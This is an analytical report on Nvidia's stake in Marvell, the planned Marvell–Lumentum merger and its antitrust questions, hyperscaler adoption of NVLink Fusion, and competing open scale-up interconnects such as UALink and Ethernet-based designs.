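Marvell's agreement to buy the laser maker Lumentum could create a closer tie to Nvidia than the March investment did. Marvell and Lumentum (2026) announced on 2 November that Lumentum's stockholders will receive 4.5 Marvell shares for each share they own and will hold about 33% of the combined company. Three of Lumentum's directors will join Marvell's seven-member board. The companies first expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2028, but Murphy said on 1 December that the end of 2027 looked increasingly achievable.

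#### What would happen to Nvidia's holding

Nvidia invested in Lumentum four weeks before it invested in Marvell. Lumentum (2026) reported that Nvidia paid $2 billion for 2,876,415 convertible preferred shares, at $695.31 each. Each one converts into one common share, according to the anonymous research page *NVIDIA strategic partnership and $2B equity investment (March 2026)*. If Nvidia still owns them when the purchase closes and receives the same terms as common stockholders, the exchange will work as follows:

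2,876,415 × 4.5 ≈ 12.9 million Marvell shares

21.8 million + 12.9 million = 34.7 million shares in all

Nvidia would own 59% more Marvell shares but a similar percentage of the company, because Marvell would issue so many new shares to Lumentum's other owners. Marvell expects to have 922 million diluted shares in the current quarter, including shares it may have to issue later. If those make up 67% of the combined company, it will have nearly 1.4 billion shares, and Nvidia will own about 2.5% of them.

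At the early December price, the 34.7 million shares would be worth $5.6 billion, $1.6 billion more than Nvidia paid for its two investments. Almost all of that gain comes from the original Marvell stake, because the Lumentum shares would convert into about $2.1 billion of Marvell stock, little more than they cost. The exchange ratio is fixed, so the value of the Lumentum shares will keep moving with Marvell's share price.

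Nvidia might also gain the right to vote for Marvell's directors, which its existing shares do not give it. Marvell and Lumentum announced terms only for Lumentum's common stock, so it is unclear whether Nvidia would receive common shares or new preferred stock with similar limits.

#### Nvidia as a customer

Nvidia's contract with Lumentum probably matters more than the shares. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced a "multibillion purchase commitment" to Lumentum and rights to some of its future capacity for advanced laser components. Contracts like this normally stay with a company when its owner changes, unless a clause ends them. Marvell would then have Nvidia as a large customer and would have to honour Nvidia's rights to Lumentum's capacity.

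This could cause trouble if lasers are scarce. If a hyperscaler wants Marvell's optical links for a rack of custom accelerators and Nvidia wants the same lasers for its own, Marvell might have to supply Nvidia first, even if it would prefer to help the hyperscaler. The agreement is nonexclusive, so Lumentum can sell to others, but neither company disclosed how much of Lumentum's capacity Nvidia can claim.

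The purchase also gives Marvell more to sell to everyone else. Marvell already offers products for UALink and Ethernet as well as NVLink, and all three will need more optical parts as copper reaches its limits. Marvell would have a strong financial reason to sell lasers to as many customers as it could supply.

### How a minority stake can soften competition

A company can compete less aggressively against a rival after buying a small stake in it, even without gaining control. Economists usually describe three ways this can happen: the investor shares in the rival's profit, learns its plans, or influences its decisions.

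#### Shared profit

When a company owns part of a rival, it recovers some of the profit on each sale it loses to that rival. Losing customers becomes less costly, so the company has a little more reason to raise its prices.

Suppose Nvidia makes a profit of $20,000 on a GPU, and Marvell makes $2,000 on the custom accelerator that would replace it. These figures are invented, but a design house does usually earn much less per chip. If Nvidia loses the sale to Marvell, its 2.4% stake entitles it to this much of Marvell's profit:

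2.4% × $2,000 = $48

If only half of the customers Nvidia loses go to Marvell, the average amount Nvidia recovers falls to $24 per lost sale. Nvidia will not change its GPU prices to recover about a tenth of one per cent of its lost profit.

Marvell's actual results lead to the same conclusion. Its net income was $693 million in the quarter TechPowerUp covered on 1 December, and Nvidia's share of that was about $17 million. Nvidia's operating profit averaged about $33 billion a quarter in its last full fiscal year.

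Nvidia owns part of Marvell, but Marvell received no Nvidia shares in the deal. When a Marvell chip replaces an Nvidia GPU, Marvell keeps its full profit and bears none of Nvidia's loss, so the investment gives it no profit motive to avoid selling such chips.

#### Information

Marvell knows a great deal about its customers' plans that would be useful to Nvidia. A design house like Marvell learns years in advance what calculations a customer's accelerator will do, how much memory it will have, and roughly when it will arrive and in what numbers. If Nvidia knew that a hyperscaler's chip was a year late, it could charge that customer more for GPUs in the meantime.

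The disclosed terms give Nvidia no way to get this information as an investor. Marvell's filing does not mention a board seat, a board observer or special access to company records. But the purchase agreement is not public, and such agreements sometimes include these rights.

Information is more likely to reach Nvidia through the technical partnership. To connect a custom accelerator to NVLink, Nvidia has to supply the chiplet and help with testing, so it will learn something about the accelerator's bandwidth, schedule and expected volume. A customer that chooses NVLink accepts this disclosure and can limit it by contract. Customers that use another network have no reason to let Marvell tell Nvidia anything about their chips.

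Google's decision is the best public evidence of how customers see this risk. It knew that Nvidia owned part of Marvell and still chose Marvell to work on inference accelerators, which compete directly with GPUs. But Google's reasons are not public, and the warrant may have helped persuade it. One large customer's decision is also weak evidence of how smaller companies see the risk, because they have less power to insist on protections.

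#### Influence

Influence over Marvell would be the most serious concern if Nvidia had it. In the example above, Marvell makes $2,000 on an accelerator that costs Nvidia $20,000 in lost profit. If Nvidia could order Marvell to turn down the work, it would give up $48 on its shares and keep the $20,000. A small stake with a lot of influence can do more harm than a larger stake with none, because an investor with a small share of a rival's profit bears almost none of the loss when the rival competes less.

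Nvidia's disclosed rights give it little influence over Marvell. It cannot vote for directors and has only about 2.4% of the votes on other matters. Marvell is a Delaware company whose directors owe duties to the company and all its stockholders, so they could not properly turn down profitable work just to protect Nvidia's GPU sales.

Marvell's stockholders have to approve the Lumentum purchase, and the terms in Marvell's March filing entitle Nvidia to vote. Nvidia could therefore vote as a Marvell investor on a purchase that also benefits it as a Lumentum investor and affects one of its suppliers. Its votes would change the outcome only if the result were very close.

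Marvell could still favour Nvidia for ordinary business reasons. It needs NVLink chiplets for customers that choose NVLink, and Nvidia could give MediaTek or Alchip better support if Marvell became difficult to work with. After the Lumentum purchase, Marvell would also want to keep Nvidia's laser orders. These pressures would exist even if Nvidia sold all its Marvell shares, and they are a better reason to doubt Marvell's independence than the $2 billion investment.

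### Competition law

US antitrust law can apply to small shareholdings. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits a company from buying "any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, and it sets no minimum percentage.

The best-known case on a minority stake also involved a supplier. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont, which had owned 23% of General Motors since about 1919. The court found that du Pont had used the stake to win much of General Motors' business in car paints and fabrics, at the expense of other suppliers. A similar complaint against Nvidia might be that its stake led Marvell to steer customers towards NVLink and away from competing networks. But du Pont's stake was nearly ten times as large, and Marvell's agreement with Google is evidence against such steering.

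Two other US rules help explain the form of the investment. Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars competitors from sharing directors, so a board seat for Nvidia could have caused legal problems. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act lets passive investors buy up to 10% of a company without notifying the authorities and waiting first, but US authorities have traditionally been reluctant to treat a competitor as passive. Nvidia may therefore have needed shares that carry no vote for directors to avoid the wait. It may still have to notify the authorities if it receives Marvell common stock in exchange for its Lumentum shares.

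The European Union's merger rules apply only when a buyer gains control, which includes decisive influence over a company's strategy. A 2.4% stake with no vote for directors falls far short of that. European authorities could still examine the commercial agreements under the rules against anticompetitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position.

Marvell did not mention a review by any competition authority in its March filing. Authorities can investigate a purchase after it closes, and they often keep early inquiries and customers' complaints confidential. In the joint announcement, Marvell (2026) listed litigation and regulatory action over the partnership among the risks. Companies routinely include such warnings, so this does not mean that Nvidia and Marvell expected a case.

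Regulators will look more closely at the Lumentum purchase, because Marvell cannot complete it without their approval. Murphy expects a quick decision, citing the "lack of competitive overlap" between the two companies. But regulators also examine whether a merged company could withhold important parts from its competitors. Marvell's rivals in optical networking need lasers too, and Nvidia's purchase commitment and capacity rights would affect how many are left for them.

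## Whether cloud companies will connect their own chips through NVLink

Amazon is the only large cloud company known to have publicly committed to using NVLink Fusion for its own accelerator, and as of early December 2026 it had no such accelerator in service. Adoption by cloud companies matters whether one sees the Marvell deal as good for customers or mainly good for Nvidia. NVLink Fusion gives customers more choice only if it suits the chips they want to build, and Nvidia earns nothing from its switches and chiplets when a custom accelerator uses another company's network.

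A company can announce its support years before it has a working chip, so the table lists each stage separately.

| Company | Accelerator | Support for NVLink Fusion | Chip in development for NVLink | NVLink system in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Announced December 2025 | Trainium4 | None |
| Microsoft | Maia | None known | None known | None known |
| Google | TPU | None known | None known | None known |
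| Meta | MTIA | None known | None known | None known |
| Rebellions, for SK Telecom | R200 | Plan announced November 2026 | R200 | None |
| d-Matrix | Inference accelerators | Joined September 2026 | Planned | None |

### Who designs Trainium

Trainium is the accelerator Amazon develops for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It handles inference as well as training. Its best-known user is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amazon connected more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips in a cluster for Anthropic.

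Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, leads the design of Amazon's Trainium chips and hires outside firms for parts of the work. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, reported that Marvell designed Trainium2 but lost Trainium3 to its smaller rival Alchip. They blamed Marvell's slow work on Trainium2 and its problems with the interposer (the layer that connects the pieces of silicon in the package), which Alchip had to help fix.

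In March 2026, Tom's Hardware described a larger role for Marvell, saying it was helping to develop "the Trainium series". The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Tom's Hardware did not say which generations it meant. Marvell's five-year agreement with AWS also covers other products, so Amazon could remain Marvell's largest custom-chip customer even without Trainium3 work. For Trainium4, Patel and colleagues expected several design houses to take part, with Alchip leading the physical design. Marvell may have a smaller share of that work.

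If this is right, Amazon doesn't need Marvell to use NVLink. Alchip has offered NVLink Fusion design services since 2025, and Amazon announced its support for the programme four months before Nvidia invested in Marvell. As TechRadar pointed out, the March announcement did not address Trainium. An NVLink version of Trainium4 would therefore be a success for NVLink Fusion, but not necessarily for the Marvell deal.

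### How Amazon links its chips now

Amazon already has a scale-up network of its own, called NeuronLink. In the larger Trainium2 system, 64 chips form a 4 × 4 × 4 grid without switches. Each chip connects directly to two neighbours in each of the three directions, and the links wrap around at the edges, a layout known as a torus. Data needs at most two steps in each direction, so the longest route is:

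2 + 2 + 2 = 6 steps

This works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but less well for the all-to-all traffic of mixture-of-experts models, because the data has to pass through several chips on the way.

For Trainium3, Amazon added switches, much as Nvidia had done. The links use PCIe, which is slow in its usual 16-lane form, but each Trainium3 chip has 144 active lanes of the faster sixth generation:

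144 lanes × 64 Gb/s ÷ 8 ≈ 1,150 GB/s each way

That is about 2.3 TB/s counting both directions. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* reports Amazon's own figure of up to 2.5 TB/s. Both figures are higher than the 1.8 TB/s of a Blackwell GPU's NVLink connection and lower than Rubin's.

The largest Trainium3 system has 144 chips, according to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025). Amazon has rented out Trainium3 systems since December 2025. Patel and colleagues expected most of the 2026 production to go into an air-cooled version with 64 chips. They called Amazon the first company other than Nvidia to deploy a switched rack-scale network.

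Amazon also stayed flexible about which switches it used. According to the same analysis, it planned to start with a small PCIe switch that was available quickly, move to a larger one, and finally adopt UALink switches. It designed some racks with a spare switch tray so that technicians could replace a tray without stopping the rack. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, operators had to clear all work off the rack before replacing a switch tray.

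Amazon evidently does not need NVLink to make a worthwhile accelerator, since its Trainium3 seems to compete well without it. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) reported in *AWS Challenger* that Trainium3 and Google's TPU matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. Their comparison covers the whole system, including Amazon's low purchasing costs, so it does not measure the quality of the network alone. The GB300 also belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is older than the Rubin GPUs that Amazon began renting out in December 2026.

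### What Amazon has said about Trainium4

In December 2025 Nvidia announced that AWS would support NVLink Fusion for Trainium4, its Graviton CPUs and its Nitro System, the hardware that handles networking and security in AWS servers. AWS planned to combine these with NVLink and Nvidia's MGX rack design.

Amazon confirmed the plan in August 2026 and extended it to NVHBM, Nvidia's custom memory. It worded the commitment cautiously, saying that Annapurna would "work with" the memory technology and that the combination would "make it possible" to use Nvidia's scale-up design. Amazon did not promise that every Trainium4 chip would use either one.

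The same statement has caused some confusion about timing. Amazon lists Trainium-based cloud servers, "including those using NVLink Fusion", among the things customers "can use today". This is probably careless drafting, because no such Trainium servers can have been in service. Amazon announced NVLink Fusion support only for the next generation of Trainium, which is due in the second half of 2027.

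Amazon gave more details of Trainium4 at its re:Invent conference in early December 2026. Haranas quoted AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying the chip would have ten times Trainium3's computing performance at 4-bit precision, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. A year earlier Amazon had promised at least six times the computing performance and four times the memory bandwidth. In the remarks on Trainium4 that Haranas reported, Garman did not mention NVLink.

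A more technical presentation two days later described Amazon's own network, NeuronLink. According to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), Trainium4 will have twice the NeuronLink bandwidth of Trainium3 and connect up to 1,152 chips in one scale-up network.

| Generation | Status in December 2026 | Scale-up network | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | In service | Direct links between chips | 64 |
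| Trainium3 | In service | PCIe switches, with UALink switches planned | 144 |
| Trainium4 | Due in the second half of 2027 | NeuronLink, with NVLink Fusion support also announced | 1,152 |

These figures don't fit easily with NVLink Fusion as Nvidia describes it. Nvidia offers a scale-up network of 72 accelerators, one-sixteenth of Amazon's 1,152. Patel and colleagues thought Amazon could extend NVLink across racks to join 144 chips or more, but that is still far from 1,152. Doubling Trainium3's bandwidth of 2.5 TB/s gives 5 TB/s, well above what a Rubin GPU gets from its NVLink connection, so an NVLink version would need more than one such connection per chip to match it.

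Amazon has used the name NeuronLink for both the direct links of Trainium2 and the PCIe switches of Trainium3, and could use it for something else again. The name alone is therefore not enough to tell whether Amazon will connect its chips through NVLink.

The most likely explanation is that Amazon is developing more than one version of Trainium4. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that the chip had two tracks, one using UALink and the other NVLink. They expected the NVLink version to take longer because Amazon would have to integrate and test Nvidia's chiplet, and because most of the Nvidia engineers with the right skills would be busy with Vera Rubin. If so, the December specifications could describe the UALink track. Amazon has not publicly said how many chips it will build for each track, or whether both will be ready in 2027.

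### Why Amazon might want NVLink too

Amazon says connecting its chips through NVLink will improve performance and efficiency, and let customers choose Nvidia GPUs, Trainium or both. Nvidia adds that its ready-made racks and established suppliers cut development costs and time. Nvidia's argument is weaker for Amazon than for most companies, since Amazon has built racks for two generations of Trainium and has a third on the way.

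A shared rack design could still be useful because Amazon also buys so many Nvidia GPUs. It plans to install 2 million more in 2027 and 2028, which would fill about 28,000 racks if all of them went into 72-GPU racks. Amazon will need the cooling, power equipment and suppliers for those racks whatever it does with Trainium, so it could save money by putting some Trainium4 chips in the same type of rack.

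Patel and colleagues believed that Amazon had negotiated favourable terms and was unlikely to pay Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%. A part that costs $100 to make sells for $400 at that margin, but for $200 at a 50% margin. They reasoned that Nvidia would accept less profit because it wants Amazon to depend on its systems.

A discount would make NVLink Fusion less like a toll. In the earlier invented example, if the customer supplies its own CPUs and network cards, halving the price of the switches would reduce the share of its original revenue that Nvidia keeps from about 8% to 4%. The GPU order is worth far more to Nvidia than such a discount would cost. Amazon announced the order and the extended NVLink Fusion plan in the same statement, so they may have been negotiated together, though neither company has said so.

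A Trainium chip that fits Nvidia's racks may also help Amazon sell to other companies. Amazon plans to sell its chips as well as rent them out through AWS. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reported that chief executive Andy Jassy had confirmed outside sales of Trainium3 for 2027. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Amazon was already testing Trainium in data centres outside AWS. Buyers who have prepared their buildings for Nvidia's racks might prefer a version that fits those racks. This is speculation about Trainium4, since Amazon has not connected its outside sales with NVLink.

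But Amazon does not need NVLink for every mixture of chips. In December 2026 it introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a new chip that keeps its data in fast on-chip memory. Dotson (2026) explained in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Trainium3 processes the prompt and the new chip generates the answer. Together they run Amazon's Ergo model at up to 2,200 tokens per second, compared with 400 on Trainium3 alone. The chips exchange data over EFA, Amazon's own scale-out network. So Amazon has used its own chips and network to build the kind of mixed-chip data centre that Nvidia and Marvell advertise.

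### Microsoft, Google and Meta

In April 2026, Burke wrote of "the inevitable momentum of NVLink" and its growing adoption across hyperscalers. But Amazon was the only one he named, and the other three have strong alternatives.

Marvell is one of several companies working with Microsoft on Maia, so Microsoft could ask Marvell for an NVLink version, but there is no public sign that it has. When Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026, it said the chip's scale-up network used standard Ethernet and could connect up to 6,144 accelerators. Switching to NVLink would mean giving up that design for a much smaller group of chips, unless Nvidia offered Microsoft something larger than its standard rack.

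Google has even less reason to change. Its TPUs use a private network called the Inter-Chip Interconnect, which joins up to 9,216 chips in the Ironwood generation from 2025. Google designs its chips, network and much of its software together, whichever design house it uses. Marvell's July agreement with Google, which came with a large share warrant, covers chips for use with TPUs.

Meta works with Broadcom on its MTIA accelerators, and Broadcom had not joined NVLink Fusion when Nvidia invested in Marvell. Patel and colleagues expected Meta to deploy its first switched scale-up network before AMD's, which was due at the end of 2026. They didn't name the technology Meta would use, but if Meta developed its own, it would have less need for NVLink.

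Tom's Hardware suggested that Broadcom's customers might eventually face pressure to put their chips in NVLink racks. That pressure could come from cloud customers who want one type of rack for everything, or from Nvidia if it offered better GPU supply in return. Neither kind of pressure is visible yet. Trainium3 and the TPU did well in Chen and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a hyperscaler can attract customers without NVLink.

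Microsoft, Google and Meta might all use NVLink Fusion for their CPUs instead. Arm, whose designs many cloud companies use in their own CPUs, joined the programme in November 2025, so its licensees can now build CPUs that connect directly to Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia would still sell the GPUs in these systems. Such a system would count as a success for NVLink Fusion, but it would be little evidence of whether cloud companies will use it for chips that replace GPUs.

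### Companies without their own racks

The smaller adopters have a better reason to choose NVLink. Rebellions, the South Korean start-up, plans to use NVLink Fusion for its R200 accelerator, and SK Telecom plans to install the systems alongside Nvidia GPUs. Rebellions lacks the experienced chip unit that allowed Amazon to develop its own switched network, and it can't spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of chips as Amazon could.

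A start-up also has to persuade customers to take a risk on it. If a telephone company builds a data centre around a start-up's own rack design and the start-up fails, the company may have to rebuild much of the site. With Nvidia's rack design, the company could order GPU racks for the same space instead. The chip still has to be good, but the customer has less to lose by trying it.

This help will make Rebellions dependent on a much larger competitor. Rebellions will need Nvidia's chiplets to ship its product, while Nvidia will be free to offer SK Telecom more GPUs instead. Rebellions is unlikely to get terms as good as Amazon's, because Amazon can credibly threaten to put all its Trainium chips on UALink, whereas Rebellions would have to redesign its product and find another rack to leave NVLink.

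The Korean plan also provides only limited evidence of demand. SK Telecom became a shareholder in Rebellions in 2024, when the start-up merged with Sapeon, a chip company SK Telecom had founded. SK Telecom therefore has a reason to support the R200 that other buyers do not have.

Start-ups could make NVLink Fusion useful without making it a large business. An order for 50,000 accelerators would be a major success for most of them, but that is only a tenth of the number of Trainium2 chips in Anthropic's cluster. To earn much from custom accelerators, Nvidia needs at least one hyperscaler to use NVLink in large quantities.

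### How large the custom-chip market is

Hyperscalers rarely publish the number of accelerators they install, and analysts often count different things. In January 2026, Counterpoint forecast that shipments of custom AI chips would triple between 2024 and 2027, or grow about 44% a year. It expected Marvell's shipments only to double, which would cut Marvell's share of the market by a third.

Marvell's later results suggest that this was too pessimistic about Marvell. Its custom-chip revenue doubled in fiscal 2026, and the company expects it to more than double again in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027. Even with no growth in the year between, that would be:

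2 × 2 = 4 times the fiscal 2025 level

Marvell also expected growth that year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell CEO pins custom silicon acceleration to second half of fiscal 2027* (2026) quotes Murphy's August forecast of "a significant acceleration" in the custom business from the second half of the year. The comparison with Counterpoint is rough because revenue can rise faster than shipments when chips become more expensive, and Marvell's custom business includes storage and network controllers. But Marvell may well hold its share, or even gain some.

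Amazon's figures also point to a fast-growing market. An article republished by Autobound reports that Amazon's custom-chip business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $25 billion and had $225 billion in commitments from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These totals include Graviton CPUs and measure what customers pay Amazon rather than what Amazon pays its suppliers, which is why they are much larger than the roughly $1.5 billion Marvell earned from all its custom chips in fiscal 2026. Neither Amazon total is a count of accelerators, so they support Counterpoint's forecast of rapid growth but don't confirm that shipments will triple.

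Custom chips have not stopped the growth in GPU sales. In March 2026 AWS planned to add more than a million Nvidia GPUs, starting that year, and by August it had ordered a further 2 million for 2027 and 2028. The later order averages about 19,000 GPUs a week over two years. According to 凤凰网, AWS installs tens of thousands of AI accelerators in a typical week of 2026, apparently counting all kinds. Amazon has the clearest plan of any hyperscaler to use NVLink for its own chips, but it will remain a very large buyer of GPUs.

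### How much of the market NVLink could reach

Counterpoint also expected Broadcom to have 60% of the design work in 2027. If Broadcom stays outside NVLink Fusion, the programme can reach at most about 40% of custom accelerators. That limit could rise if Broadcom joined or lost customers to Marvell, Alchip or MediaTek.

The practical figure is lower, because that 40% includes chips whose owners prefer other networks. Some of Google's TPU work goes to MediaTek and Marvell, and Microsoft's Maia uses Ethernet. That leaves Amazon and the smaller adopters. Suppose Amazon accounted for half of the 40% and put half of its new accelerators on NVLink:

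40% × ½ × ½ = 10% of the custom market

Both halves are guesses, and Amazon's December specifications suggest the second is too high. Rebellions, d-Matrix and other start-ups would add a little. NVLink Fusion could do much better if another hyperscaler adopted it, but none has publicly said it plans to.

NVLink Fusion is unlikely to reach even 10% of the custom-accelerator market in 2027. Amazon does not expect Trainium4 systems to enter production until the second half of that year, and the NVLink version may come later than the other one. The designers of most custom accelerators that will ship in 2027 have already chosen a different network. As of early December 2026, no custom accelerator using NVLink Fusion was publicly known to be in commercial service.

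## Whether open interconnects offer a way around NVLink

A cloud company can build a fast rack of custom accelerators without Nvidia's switches, and by December 2026 its best open option was a modified form of Ethernet. Such options limit how far the Marvell deal can lock customers in, because they can choose another network if Nvidia charges too much for its switches and chiplets. UALink, the open standard that several of Nvidia's rivals and customers wrote to compete with NVLink, looked weaker than a year earlier. Marvell had been developing UALink switches but cancelled them in December.

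### UALink

In May 2024 eight companies, including AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, said they would write an open standard for scale-up networks. AMD and Intel needed a way to join their accelerators into groups as large as Nvidia's. The cloud companies wanted to connect their own chips with a network they could buy from more than one supplier. Broadcom was one of the eight but had left the leading group by October 2024, when the others formed the UALink Consortium with Amazon Web Services and Astera Labs, a maker of connectivity chips.

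The consortium published version 1.0 of UALink in April 2025. UALink's main purpose is to let one accelerator read and write another's memory directly. On an ordinary network, software has to pack data into a message before sending it, which takes too long if a processing core needs only one small piece of data. A request over UALink takes much the same route as one over NVLink. The accelerator's UALink circuits attach the destination's identification number to the request and pack it with other requests into a 640-byte block, which travels through a switch.

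Every block is the same size, so the switch can handle each one in a short and predictable time. If a block arrives damaged, the link sends it again without involving the software. The identification number has 10 bits, so a group can have at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, accelerators.

Each UALink lane carries 200 Gb/s each way, about the same as an NVLink lane in the Blackwell generation. Designers usually group four lanes into a port, which gives 100 GB/s each way. A Rubin GPU gets 1,500 GB/s each way from NVLink, so a UALink accelerator would need this many ports to match it:

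1,500 GB/s ÷ 100 GB/s = 15 ports, or 60 lanes

UALink's speed depends on how many lanes a designer can fit on the chip and how many switches the customer will pay for, so the standard itself doesn't make it slower than NVLink.

Version 1.0 did not include arithmetic in the switches, a feature NVLink already had. The consortium planned to add it in a later version, along with a cheaper option that runs at 128 Gb/s per lane, the same speed as PCIe 7.0.

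The larger problem was that nobody had a UALink switch to sell. Designing a large switch chip takes years, and few companies would start before the standard was settled. AMD could not wait because it wanted to sell a 72-GPU rack in 2026.

### UALink traffic on Ethernet switches

AMD's Helios rack competes directly with Nvidia's NVL72. The first Helios systems use UALink over Ethernet (UALoE), which wraps UALink's memory reads and writes in Ethernet packets. An Ethernet switch can forward these packets without supporting UALink, so AMD can use switch chips already on the market.

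INTERNET Watch's *Scale-up Network（6）「UALoE」とは何か？* (2026) points out that the UALink Consortium did not write UALoE, although the name suggests an official branch of the standard. The article also links UALoE to AMD's hurry to announce Helios. UALoE's origin matters to a customer that wants an open network, because any consortium member can build to a consortium's published standard and has a say in the next version. With UALoE, another accelerator company would depend on how much AMD and its partners choose to share.

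AMD has announced 3.6 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth for each GPU in Helios, or 260 TB/s for the rack. Nvidia promised the same figures for Rubin before it cut them. If AMD delivers these figures, Helios will have 20% more scale-up bandwidth than Nvidia's current rack, but Nvidia's revision is a reason to wait for measurements.

Helios needs a lot of switching capacity. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which announced its version of the rack in December 2025, chose Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, a switch chip that handles 102.4 Tb/s. Each GPU sends 1.8 TB/s, or 14.4 Tb/s:

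14.4 Tb/s × 72 GPUs ≈ 1,037 Tb/s

1,037 Tb/s ÷ 102.4 Tb/s ≈ 10.1 switch chips

A rack therefore needs at least 11 switch chips. Twelve would be more convenient, because each GPU could then run six of its 72 lanes to every switch. Nvidia's Blackwell rack uses 18 switch chips to provide half the bandwidth per GPU, so Ethernet hardware has no obvious disadvantage in size.

### Broadcom's Ethernet and ESUN

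Broadcom sells more Ethernet switch chips than anyone else and had little to gain from a new kind of switch. In 2025 it published its own proposal, Scale-Up Ethernet, which adapts Ethernet for the traffic between accelerators.

Ordinary Ethernet suits large messages. Each packet carries a header with addresses and other information, and in a typical data-centre network the headers take up about 46 bytes. Broadcom's version can shorten them to 10. For a 64-byte memory read, the share of the link that carries useful data changes a great deal:

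64 ÷ (64 + 46) = 58% with ordinary headers

64 ÷ (64 + 10) = 86% with short headers

For a 4,096-byte message, both figures are about 99% or higher, so the change helps mainly with small reads and writes.

Ordinary Ethernet switches may also discard packets when they run out of space, and the sender has to detect the loss and resend them. Broadcom added a credit system, in which a chip transmits only when the next device has signaled that it has room. If a packet is damaged on the way, the sending end of that link resends it immediately. Broadcom built both features into Tomahawk Ultra, a 51.2 Tb/s switch chip it introduced in July 2025. It gives the delay through the chip as 250 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

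Three months later a larger group of companies started Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN) within the Open Compute Project. ESUN covers header formats, error handling and ways to avoid losing packets on the links and in the switches. It leaves the accelerator's side of the connection to other standards. Two accelerators could therefore both work with an ESUN switch and still be unable to read each other's memory. A customer could choose between switches but couldn't freely mix accelerators in one group.

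Arista, a large maker of Ethernet switches, announced one of the first complete designs in October 2026. ServerNews' *Arista представила интерконнект Etherlink SU-144 для кластеров ИИ и НРС* (2026) reports that the design can connect up to 144 accelerators in one rack and 1,024 across several. The racks would draw 100 to 400 kilowatts and be entirely liquid-cooled. Arista offers three layouts. One puts servers at the front of a chassis and switch cards at the back, another joins them through a shared backplane, and the third connects separate racks.

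Arista also expects bandwidth to reach 6.5 petabits per second per rack with future optics. Shared among 144 accelerators, that is:

6,500 Tb/s ÷ 144 ≈ 45 Tb/s, or 5.6 TB/s per accelerator

This would be nearly twice Rubin's NVLink bandwidth if Arista counts both directions, as Nvidia does. But it is a goal for later hardware, and Nvidia will probably have a faster NVLink by the time Arista reaches it.

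According to ServerNews, the companies working on ESUN include AMD, Meta and Microsoft, which all helped to start UALink. They also include d-Matrix, a start-up that joined NVLink Fusion a month before Arista's announcement. So d-Matrix has not treated NVLink Fusion as an exclusive commitment, and it may be able to use its work on Ethernet to bargain with Nvidia.

### How the networks compare

The bandwidth figures in the table are totals for both directions. The NVLink and Microsoft Maia 200 figures are for current products, while the Helios figure is AMD's announced specification.

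| | NVLink | Native UALink | UALink over Ethernet | Other Ethernet designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per accelerator | 3 TB/s (Rubin) | 0.2 TB/s per four-lane port | 3.6 TB/s (Helios) | 2.8 TB/s (Maia 200) |
| Largest group | 72 | 1,024 in the standard | 72 (Helios) | 144 per rack or 1,024 across racks (Arista); 6,144 (Maia 200) |
| Makers of switch chips | Nvidia | Astera Labs has plans | Broadcom, potentially others | Broadcom, Marvell and others |
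| In service by December 2026 | Yes, with Nvidia GPUs | None publicly known | First systems due around the end of 2026 | Yes, Maia 200 |

The group sizes are not quite comparable because Microsoft's group of 6,144 chips has more than one layer of switches, so some data takes a longer route than it would in an NVL72 rack. A large group helps only if the software can place the chips that exchange the most data close together.

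Delay is harder to compare because companies measure different things. The UALink Consortium's target of less than a microsecond (1,000 nanoseconds) covers a request to another accelerator and the reply. Broadcom's figure of 250 nanoseconds covers only one pass through a switch, not the time data spends in the cables and accelerators. Nvidia says NVLink has a third of the delay of "off-the-shelf Ethernet". That may well be true of an ordinary Ethernet switch, but a customer building a scale-up network would buy a switch designed for the purpose. An independent test of all these networks with the same workload would settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

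NVLink's clearest advantage is that Nvidia has run it in 72-GPU racks for two generations, so its engineers have already encountered many of the faults that appear only when thousands of racks are in use. Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPU show that other companies can build good scale-up networks, but Amazon and Google developed theirs largely for their own use. A smaller company would have to buy one, and the Ethernet racks it could buy are only now becoming available.

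### Marvell's move from UALink to Ethernet

Marvell supported both NVLink and UALink almost from the beginning. In June 2025, a few weeks after it said it would offer NVLink Fusion, it announced a custom UALink product. Customers could have Marvell build UALink connections into their accelerators and design matching switches. Marvell also helped start ESUN that October, so it was working on three competing approaches before Nvidia invested.

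In January 2026 Marvell agreed to pay about $540 million for XConn, a start-up that makes switches for PCIe and CXL (a standard that lets processors share memory over PCIe wiring). Marvell said XConn's engineers would strengthen its UALink switch team. Marvell expected little revenue from the purchase at first. On its earnings call for the quarter that ended in January, it forecast that XConn and Celestial AI together would bring in about $250 million in fiscal 2028, less than 2% of the roughly $15 billion in total revenue it then expected for that year.

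Marvell did not drop UALink when Nvidia invested at the end of March, and Murphy still listed it among customers' options in May. Marvell also continued to develop Ethernet hardware, and in July it promoted a new switch chip, the Teralynx T100. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Morgan, 2026) describes the chip as combining low delay with high radix, meaning a large number of ports. A switch with more ports can connect more accelerators directly, so data passes through fewer switches.

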